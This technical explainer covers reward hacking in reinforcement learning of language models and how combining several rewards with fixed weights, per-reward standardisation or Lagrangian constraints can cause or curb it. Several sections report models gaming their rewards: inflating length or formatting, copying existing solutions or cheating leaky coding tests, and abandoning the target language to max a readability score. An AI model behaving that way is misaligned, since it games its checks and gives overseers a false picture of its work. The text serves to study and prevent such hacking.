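# Training against several rewards with learned weights or constraints to resist reward hacking

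## What is reward hacking, and why train against more than one reward?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model's reward keeps rising while its behaviour gets worse by the standard its developers care about. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For language models, the score comes from a stand-in for quality, such as a second model fitted to human preferences or a suite of software tests, because nobody knows how to write quality as a formula. Every stand-in gives some bad answers high scores, and training tends to push the model towards those answers. One family of remedies trains against several rewards at once and uses constraints, judges or adaptive rules to set how much each reward counts.

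### From human preferences to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible answers y to a prompt x. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and much later work builds on this method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers, and then had the contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a language model that outputs a single score r(x, y).

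The link between rankings and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. In the notation of Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, the probability that a person prefers answer y¹ to answer y⁰ is

$$P(y^1 \succ y^0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^1) - r(x,y^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should pick each half the time. If one scores a full point higher, people should pick it about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, which makes it harder to set a threshold on a score. The fit is also rough. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of contractors outside their training data 69.6% of the time, though the contractors agreed with each other only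 about 73% of the time.

OpenAI then trained the policy to score well on the reward model without straying too far from where it began. The starting point is the *reference policy* π_ref, and the objective, leaving out an optional term for retaining pretraining skills, is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the log ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy has not changed. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, and OpenAI included the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

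OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to turn scores into changes in the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had proposed PPO for games and simulated robots. PPO computes an *advantage* for each step of an answer, which is how much better the result was than a second learned network, the value function, predicted. It then raises the probability of steps with positive advantage and lowers the rest, but it clips the ratio of new to old probabilities. With the usual setting of 0.2, an update gains nothing from making a good step more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the policy that produced the answers. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The paper also tested a KL penalty, measured against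 the most recent policy, whose coefficient doubles when an update changes the policy too much and halves when it changes it too little. This penalty did slightly worse than clipping, but it is an early example of a weight that is adjusted automatically during training.

Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs less memory. GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of G answers to one prompt, scores them all, and compares each with its siblings:

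$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four out of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, it gets about 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation biases training toward questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. GRPO as first designed keeps the KL penalty, but according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations now drop it by setting β to zero.

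### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average training reward that a policy earns and J₂(π) for its average *true reward*, the thing developers actually want. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

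Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress in training and is in fact a loss.

This is very hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and training rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0. Both rewards rank the answers in the same order. But a policy that always gives the middle answer earns a training reward of 0.1 and a true reward of 0.9, while a policy that chooses between the best and worst answers by coin toss earns 0.5 on both. The training reward therefore ranks the second policy higher, although its true reward is lower. Language models do randomise, so ranking the answers correctly is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

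When the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable stand-in for the true reward does exist, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem. However, language models are not trained by choosing from a short list of policies.

One can fairly object that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too strict, since a reward counts as hackable if even one bad pair of policies exists. They concede that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. If true reward rises during training and then falls to a level still above where it started, only Skalse's definition counts the fall as hacking. That makes it more useful for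 deciding when to stop training or how to weight a reward, because the fall is what people making those decisions want to prevent.

### The curve that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to carefully measure such declines. Because human labels were too expensive, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

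The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where this β is a fitted constant unrelated to the KL coefficient. The α term gives the early gains and the β term the eventual damage, and a little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so lasted longer before the decline. More preference data helped too. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion.

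Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will have learned to reward length, and it will keep doing so after the extra words stop helping.

At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so adding the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. Rashidinejad and Tian later proved a similar result for methods that fit a policy directly to a fixed set of preference pairs. In their construction, a single unlucky comparison involving a rarely seen bad answer can pull the policy towards that answer, and staying close to the reference policy does not prevent this.

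One example from the gold-model experiment shows both overoptimisation and the experiment's limits. Gao and colleagues posed the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", sampled many answers, and kept whichever the proxy scored highest. Out of 10 samples, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. The experiment also leaves out the gap between labels and human intent, which Gao, posting as leogao on the Alignment Forum, wrote "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of specifying the right objective.

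### Hacking in current models

Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) still describe overoptimisation as a persistent obstacle in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. They list length, markdown formatting, particular phrases and emojis as features that policies inflate. They attribute the problem to the reward model, which stays fixed while the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was fitted to.

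Much training now replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This removes the learned score, but a test suite is also a stand-in for the real goal. In a small single-author study, *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects. Nearly all the models sometimes searched for an existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui's explanation is that they learned this habit from training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but the study did not train any models to test it.

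Other studies train models with reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in coding environments with exploitable rewards, then measured it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that the model can pass only by cheating. Some versions of the model had first gone through "character training", which aims to instil stated rules or values, but this did not prevent the hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds built for safety research and also found that reinforcement learning did not correct the failures. It concludes that hacking is structural, a consequence of capable models optimising stand-ins for the intended goal, but toy grids are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

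### The case for several rewards

The case for training against several rewards has to be practical, because adding rewards does not get around Skalse's theorem. A weighted sum of ten rewards is still one reward function, and it is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Constraints are a little different because they rule out some policies, and Skalse and colleagues name constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative to plain reward maximisation. But their proof covers any set of policies with some "volume", and a constraint that can be met with room to spare normally leaves such a set.

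Response quality has several parts, and they can conflict. When a user asks for something harmful, for example, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models. OpenAI acknowledged the mismatch and left the harder design decision to later work. A single reward model leaves any such priority implicit in thousands of rankings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression, in which combining truthfulness, tone and safety into one number gives the same score to very different answers, which may include a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

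With separate *component rewards*, a developer can see which scores are driving a rise in the total. If the brevity score rises sharply while the correctness score stays flat, the developer knows where to look for a problem. The developer can also replace a faulty component with a better one, or change priorities by adjusting a weight instead of collecting new rankings.

Training against several rewards is attractive mainly because one reward may penalize behavior that another wrongly rewards. For instance, a length penalty can offset a reward model's bias toward long answers. This works only when the second reward addresses the first one's weakness. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a set-up with two rewards, one for passing a deliberately leaky test program and one for laying out the reasoning in the required format. The format reward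 doesn't depend on whether the program cheats, so a response that exploits the leak and follows the format earns both rewards. A strict test program would expose the cheating, but the experiment uses it only to audit the results. Ensembles, meaning several reward models trained for the same job, can fail in the same way if all the models share a weakness.

### Two ways for a combination to fail

Training against several rewards requires an *aggregation* rule that combines them into the one number the algorithm uses. The rewards can be flawed, and so can this rule. Skalse and colleagues have a toy example that covers both problems. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If the reward counts only the attic, it is a flawed measure of a clean house, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though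 two clean rooms are better than one.

Now suppose the robot has three perfectly accurate rewards, one per room, added with equal weights. The true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3. The summed reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), although their true values are 2.5 and 3. The robot therefore cleans the wrong rooms, and better sensors wouldn't help because the fault is in the weights. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same weights wouldn't reverse any rankings, so whether a crude weighting is safe depends on values that the developer may not know.

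The gold-model experiment used a single reward, so its failure came entirely from a flawed component, not from how rewards were combined. With several rewards, the two failures are harder to distinguish, because a weight both expresses how much a quality matters and sets how hard training pushes on the measure of that quality. If a reward model is reliable only up to a certain score (its *proxy point*), a heavy weight on it will drive the policy past that score sooner, even if the weight accurately reflects what the developer wants.

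## What can go wrong when rewards are added with fixed weights?

The simplest aggregation rule multiplies each component reward by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With K rewards, an answer y to a prompt x earns

$$R_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed weights as common practice in training language models. A weighted sum works with PPO and GRPO without any change to either algorithm.

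Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models on a sum of rewards with fixed weights. A program earned 0.60 for passing every test, up to 0.30 for resembling a reference solution, 0.25 for running without errors, up to 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for correct formatting, valid syntax and successful compilation. Speed counted only if the program passed every test, so a failing program could earn at most 0.70 and always scored below a passing one, which earned at least 0.95. Guaranteeing this order requires knowing the range of every reward in advance, and developers don't know it when a reward comes from a learned model with an arbitrary scale.

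### Finding the weights

Developers usually find weights by training a model, scoring it on held-out prompts, changing the weights and training again. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this "a semi-blind manual process". Developers try only a few of the possible weightings, so an acceptable result may still be far from the best one. The guide also warns that outcomes may not change in proportion to weights. For example, doubling the weight on a power station's output may not double the output.

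Reducing a reward's weight can have little effect until the cut is large. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME, a set of competition problems; under GRPO, the rate changed by less than half a percentage point. Overlong answers clearly increased only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that keeping answers short is much easier to learn than solving the problems, so the model still learns it first after a moderate cut in the length weight.

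Weights that work in a short run can fail in a longer one. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and equal weights, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about 100 steps. Correctness dipped, recovered, and then began to fall again after about 400 of the 500 steps. A developer who chose weights using 300-step trials would have missed the second fall. *SAW* (2026) reports a related pattern in training for tool use, where the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing, so a weighting that suits one of these phases may not suit the other.

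The effect of adding rewards together also depends on the model. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained two models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability rose slightly in both models, from 0.66 to 0.69 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.89 to 0.92 in Llama3-8B. Accuracy stayed at 0.68 in Qwen2.5-7B but fell slightly in Llama3-8B, from 0.59 to 0.57.

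### Trade-offs that a sum cannot select

Suppose a model can give one of three answers, and two rewards score them (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Each answer is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no alternative scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. The set of Pareto-optimal answers is called the *Pareto front*. With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums for the three answers are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third answer never has the highest sum.

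Maximising a weighted sum of the two rewards means sliding a straight line outwards across their graph until it touches the last attainable point. If the front has a dent, making it non-convex, no choice of weights selects the points inside the dent. *ParetoHqD* (2025) and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) both present this as a basic limitation of weighted sums in training language models.

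The objection is weaker for language models because they choose their answers at random. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that when policies can randomise, the set of attainable average rewards is convex and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. In the example, a policy that chooses between the first two answers by coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third answer on both rewards. However, the theorem covers all possible policies in a finite problem, and a real network may not be able to represent every mixture.

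A weighted sum also gives no extra credit for balancing the rewards within each answer, so a good average may not be what the developer wants. A model that alternates between helpful but harmful answers and harmless but useless ones can have respectable averages on both rewards while giving every user a bad answer. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for a commuter, who may want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or on each one.

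Even with randomisation, some trade-offs are hard to select. Qiu and colleagues consider two actions with rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two scores 0.5, so training doesn't favour an even mixture over either extreme. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy always takes the second action. A KL penalty, if training includes one, would break the tie in favour of mixtures close to the reference policy. Qiu and colleagues instead recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable value of each reward. In this example, the even mixture is then the best policy under equal weights.

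### What the total conceals

Adding rewards together also hides which ones an answer earned. Suppose three rewards measure correctness, format and length, in that order, and each has a weight of 1. A correct answer in the wrong format (1, 0, 0) and a wrong answer in the right format (0, 1, 0) both score 1, so the training algorithm treats them the same.

Scoring two answers the same is harmless if the developer considers them equally good. Fixed weights cause trouble when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because the policy can raise the total through the easy reward alone, even if none of the rewards is faulty. Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, and in one of their maths runs the total rose while accuracy fell.

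GRPO discards more information when it divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues take two answers to one prompt, scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though it satisfies one more requirement than the other answer in the first case and two more in the second. This happens because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the totals.

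### GRPO follows the reward that varies most

Ichihara and colleagues showed that this division has nothing to do with a more serious problem, which is that rewards with a large spread dominate the sum. Let R be the total of K rewards, with any weights already multiplied in, and let μ and σ be its mean and standard deviation over the answers to a prompt. The GRPO advantage is A = (R − μ)/σ. To see how closely it follows a single reward Rᵢ, start with the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The covariance of Rᵢ with a sum is the sum of its covariances with each term, including itself, so

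$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)\Big),$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of Rᵢ. Dividing by the standard deviations of Rᵢ and A, which are σᵢ and 1, gives the correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.1, and their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then follows the second reward almost entirely. A reward's average doesn't appear in the formula, so a reward that gives every answer 0.9 has no influence, because its standard deviation is zero.

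A reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, so equal weights give equal influence only if the rewards vary equally. This formula is exact for an infinitely large group of answers, and a group of eight gives a noisy approximation of it.

A large spread may also be only noise. In a toy problem with 50 possible actions, Ichihara and colleagues created three rewards by adding noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 to the same underlying value. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though they indicated the best action more accurately.

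In their main experiment, they trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned score for translation accuracy, and jReadability, a score for how easy Japanese text is to read. jReadability scores varied more than BLEURT scores throughout the GRPO run they plotted. As a check not used in training, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model. The table also includes their remedy, MO-GRPO.

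| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judge's win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

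GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The effect was largest in Llama, which sometimes stopped writing Japanese altogether. One of its translations was a simple English sentence about technology, which scored 0.99 for readability. But the judge preferred the GRPO versions of Sarashina and Qwen to the originals, so a drop in BLEURT didn't always mean a worse translation overall. Oddly, the judge also preferred Qwen's MO-GRPO translations 88.8% of the time, even though MO-GRPO left Qwen's two rewards almost unchanged. The study had no human evaluators who could have explained why.

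### Standardising each reward separately

MO-GRPO moves the division. It standardises each reward within the group of answers first, and adds the results afterwards:

$$A^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}.$$

After standardising, each reward has a standard deviation of 1. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √K, and each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. With two rewards, each correlation is 0.71. Multiplying a reward by 100 before standardising doesn't change this, so a developer who wants unequal weights has to apply them afterwards.

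A second translation experiment, from English into Chinese, helps to separate the effect of the flawed readability score from the effect of how the rewards were added. The score again favoured text in the wrong language. After GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a heavy penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability score. With this change, plain GRPO produced only 1.2% non-Chinese output, and its win rate against the original model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate was 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it. Fixing the readability score therefore worked about as well as changing how the rewards were combined, but it required someone to notice the loophole first.

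Giving two conflicting rewards equal influence can stop a model from learning. Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to follow instructions, using a reward model that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO, which gives the rewards equal influence, ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. They consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards. That is reasonable if GRPO's higher reward-model score came only from longer answers, but the experiment didn't measure whether the answers had improved.

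NVIDIA's GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) begins with the same standardisation. It then multiplies each standardised reward by its weight, adds them, and standardises the sums again across the whole training batch, which covers many prompts. The sums for each prompt already average zero, so this last step just divides every sum in the batch by the same number. The division keeps the size of the updates stable as the number of rewards grows, whereas the MO-GRPO advantage grows with each added reward. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

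GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' tests, but on AIME both models they tested scored lower after GDPO than before training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO. Both methods greatly reduced overlong answers, but GDPO gave up less accuracy to do so.

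Results from other groups are mixed. *CorrGRPO* compares the two methods on four coding benchmarks. They scored almost the same for models of up to 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 48.9% to 47.3% at 7 billion. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model without correct answers to check against. Separate standardisation peaked at 73.0% on school maths problems and stayed at that level through training, whereas summing first peaked early and then gradually declined.

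Hu and colleagues propose a different change in *CorrGRPO*. They keep the weighted sum and replace only GRPO's divisor, using the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. Models trained this way beat those trained with GRPO or GDPO on average at every size tested. However, the new divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so it changes how strongly training responds to a prompt but not which reward dominates within the group.

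### When a trivial difference counts as much as being right

An example with four answers shows a serious weakness of separate standardisation. Their correctness scores are (1, 0, 1, 0) and their style scores are (0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.52), so the two wrong answers have very slightly better style.

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Advantage from the plain sum | Standardised correctness | Standardised style | Sum of the two |
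|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.52 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.52 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The plain totals are 1.50 for correct answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, with a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Standardising these totals gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1, the same as if correctness were the only reward. When the two rewards are standardised separately, correctness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while style has a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of only 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 turns a style gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2, as large as the gap for correctness. Because the wrong answers have the higher style score, the two rewards cancel and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. GDPO's batch step can't help, because the summed advantages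 it divides are already zero.

The style gap could easily be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves, for a single reward, that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisier as the reward's variance shrinks. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes as a guard against near-zero variance. The MO-GRPO code adds 0.0001, which leaves correct answers in the example with an advantage of about 0.01. The constant would have to be far larger to matter.

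Separate standardisation is also only a partial fix for hidden profiles. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that it generally distinguishes answers with equal totals, which the plain sum can't do. But the distinction depends on how the rewards happen to be spread over the group, not on their importance. For example, four answers might have correctness, format and length profiles of (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Because fewer answers earned the format and length rewards, separate standardisation gives the two correct answers about −0.15 and the two wrong ones about +0.15, so training would discourage the correct answers.

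*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, similarly warns that standardising every reward removes the priority given to correctness. The warning is based on four runs, none of which beat the book's baseline and one of which ran out of memory. These runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic already supports the claim well.

In one test, Ichihara and colleagues avoided much of the problem by measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older set of translations, and keeping those values fixed throughout training. This also prevented the readability hack, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. With fixed values, if style scores typically have a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.02 becomes 0.2, so correctness still has the most influence on the total reward. However, typical spreads differ between kinds of text, so values measured on one dataset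 may be wrong for another. Even so, a fixed scale seems safer than one that magnifies whatever differences remain in a small group.

### How developers combine rewards

According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 modifies GRPO's normalisation: it subtracts the group's mean from the summed reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. DeepSeek made the change to remove GRPO's bias towards certain levels of question difficulty. The change doesn't balance several rewards, because the division scaled every advantage in a group by the same number and so had no effect on which reward dominated.

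In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the division learned to choose tools about as well as with ordinary GRPO, but it produced the required format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under GRPO and 81% under GDPO. One likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Ordinary GRPO enlarges the format signal whenever all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, but without the division that signal stays small. This result doesn't establish that DeepSeek's much larger model has the same problem.

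Widely used training software, including Hugging Face's TRL, verl and NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, can now standardise each reward separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample TRL configuration that standardises two rewards and then adds them, with a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for format. In the four-answer example, giving style a weight of 0.5 would leave the correct answers with an advantage of 0.5 before any batch scaling. That is enough for training to reinforce them, but the developer still has to choose the weight by hand.

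## How does a constraint turn the weights into something learned?

Developers often know what level of a quality they need but not what weight would produce it. For instance, they may want to keep the average harm score below some limit without knowing whether harm should count 0.7 or 1.4 times as much as helpfulness. If they state that limit as a constraint, the training algorithm finds the weight.

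### From a threshold to a weight

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, define it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem plus a list of cost functions, each with a threshold. A policy is feasible if its expected total for every cost stays within the threshold, and the goal is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. For a language model answering a single prompt, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is one action. With the thresholds written as floors, the problem is

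$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r_0] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] \ge b_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,N.$$

Here r₀ is the primary reward, r₁ to r_N are the constrained rewards, and b₁ to b_N are their floors. The averages run over prompts and the policy's own answers. A limit on harm fits the same form, because keeping a harm score below 2 is the same as keeping its negative above −2.

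The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 and fold the constraints into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}[r_0] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i\big(\mathbb{E}[r_i] - b_i\big).$$

Suppose that, for any policy, an opponent picks the multipliers that make this total as small as possible. If one reward is below its floor, its bracket is negative, and the opponent can push the total down without limit by raising that reward's multiplier. If every reward is at or above its floor, the opponent can do no better than to set the multipliers to zero, which leaves the original objective. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

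For fixed multipliers, the terms μᵢbᵢ are constants that no policy can change. What remains is ordinary training with a KL penalty on the combined reward

$$R_\mu(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

This is a weighted sum like those in the previous section, with a weight of 1 on the primary reward and the multipliers as the other weights. To update a multiplier, the algorithm compares the reward's current average with its floor:

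$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_i - \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[r_i] - b_i)\big).$$

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the reward is below the level the constraint requires and falls, though never below zero, when the reward is above it. Primal-dual training alternates between updating the multiplier and updating the policy.

### An example with two answers

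Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, and the KL coefficient β is 1. The task reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. The constrained reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and its average has a floor of 0.6. That average equals the probability of the second answer, so the policy has to give the second answer at least 60% of the time.

For any fixed multipliers, the best policy has a known formula, which Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, state as

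$$\pi_\mu(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R_\mu(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the second answer's probability is e^μ/(e + e^μ). The table shows what happens with a step size of 1 if the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier.

| Update | Multiplier | Probability of the second answer | Shortfall from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
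| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.339 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.399 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 0.793 | 0.448 | 0.152 |
| Limit | 1.405 | 0.600 | 0 |

Each update adds the shortfall to the multiplier, so the steps shrink as the policy approaches the floor. The multiplier settles when the odds of the second answer, e^(μ−1), equal 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which gives μ = 1 + ln 1.5 ≈ 1.405.

The final multiplier also gives the rate at which the best attainable objective rises as the floor is lowered. Lowering the floor from 0.6 to 0.59 would raise that objective by about 0.014, which is 0.01 times the multiplier. With a floor of 0.2, the multiplier would be zero, because the policy gives the second answer 26.9% of the time without any constraint.

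Unlike a fixed weight, the multiplier also adjusts to the scale of the constrained reward. If that reward and its floor were both 100 times larger, the multiplier would settle at a value 100 times smaller, 0.01405, and the final policy would be the same. The step size would still need adjusting, because each shortfall would be 100 times larger and each change in the multiplier would have 100 times the effect.

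### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

A ceiling requires an average to be at most some value, so its multiplier has a minus sign in the combined reward. If the example had a ceiling of 0.2 instead of a floor of 0.6, the constrained reward would have a weight of −0.386, and training would make the second answer less likely than the task reward alone would.

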